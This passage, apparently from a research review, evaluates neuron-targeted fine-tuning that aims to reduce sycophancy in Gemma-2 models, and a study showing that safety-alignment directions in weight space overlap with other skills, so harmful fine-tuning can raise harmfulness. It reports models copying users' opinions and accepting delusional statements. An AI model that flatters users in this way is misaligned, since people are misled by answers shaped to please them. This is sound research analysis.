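3. They translated the probe's weights back into the model's own coordinates and kept the largest ones until these made up 20% of the total. This selected 3.2% of the coordinates in the smaller model and 2.8% in the larger one.
4. They trained only the feed-forward weights connected to those coordinates, with a penalty for moving the outputs away from the original model's.

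The paper calls these coordinates neurons, although they are entries in the vector that passes between layers. A probe finds coordinates that predict sycophancy, but they may not cause it.

The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view rather than a neutral answer. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues repeated pinpoint tuning, which trains attention heads.

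| Model and method | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, untrained | 91.3% | 50.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, heads | 89.8% | 50.1% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, selected neurons | 50.0% | 79.6% | 50.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 98.6% | 74.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, heads | 98.7% | 74.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, selected neurons | 83.4% | 86.1% | 60.8% |

Training the selected neurons greatly reduced sycophancy on two of the three topics. On politics it increased sycophancy in both models, although the paper's text lists that test among the improvements. The smaller model's scores of about 50% match random guessing between two answers, so it may have stopped following the user without learning to judge the question. On another benchmark, both models copied users' opinions less but accepted delusional statements more.

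These experiments can't show whether the method avoids an alignment tax, because they include no test of general ability. They also don't compare the selected neurons with random ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it is easy to overtrain a few neurons and cause catastrophic forgetting.

### Evidence that safety shares its weights with other skills

Methods that train safety neurons work best if other skills make little use of the weights that safety depends on. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a separation in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They studied directions in weight space, each of which can involve many weights.

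For each weight matrix, they took the change made by alignment training and found its k strongest directions, which form the columns of a matrix U_k. For any later update Δ, the part that lies along these directions is

U_k U_kᵀ Δ

The alignment directions made learning more effective whether its results were useful or harmful, which suggests that they aren't specific to safety. In one experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, then kept only part of the update. Keeping the part along the strongest half of the alignment directions raised mathematics accuracy from 0.47 to 0.55 and harmfulness from 1.55 to 1.80 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping the part along the same number of random directions raised mathematics accuracy only to 0.52 and harmfulness to 1.68.

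They also compared the main directions of different updates. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own part of weight space, the updates from both should overlap there. But in the aligned models, the updates from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. In models trained only for safety, the strongest overlap was between the updates from mathematics and safety training. The results were similar when the safety training used DPO. No single layer separated safety from other learning.

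This doesn't rule out refusal neurons, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested directions taken from whole updates, not sets of rows chosen by a search like SCA's. But their results suggest that SCA may do better than random rows because its search finds rows where any kind of training has a large effect. Researchers could check this by training the same rows on mathematics. If the model also learned mathematics faster than it did with random rows, SCA's advantage would not be specific to refusal.
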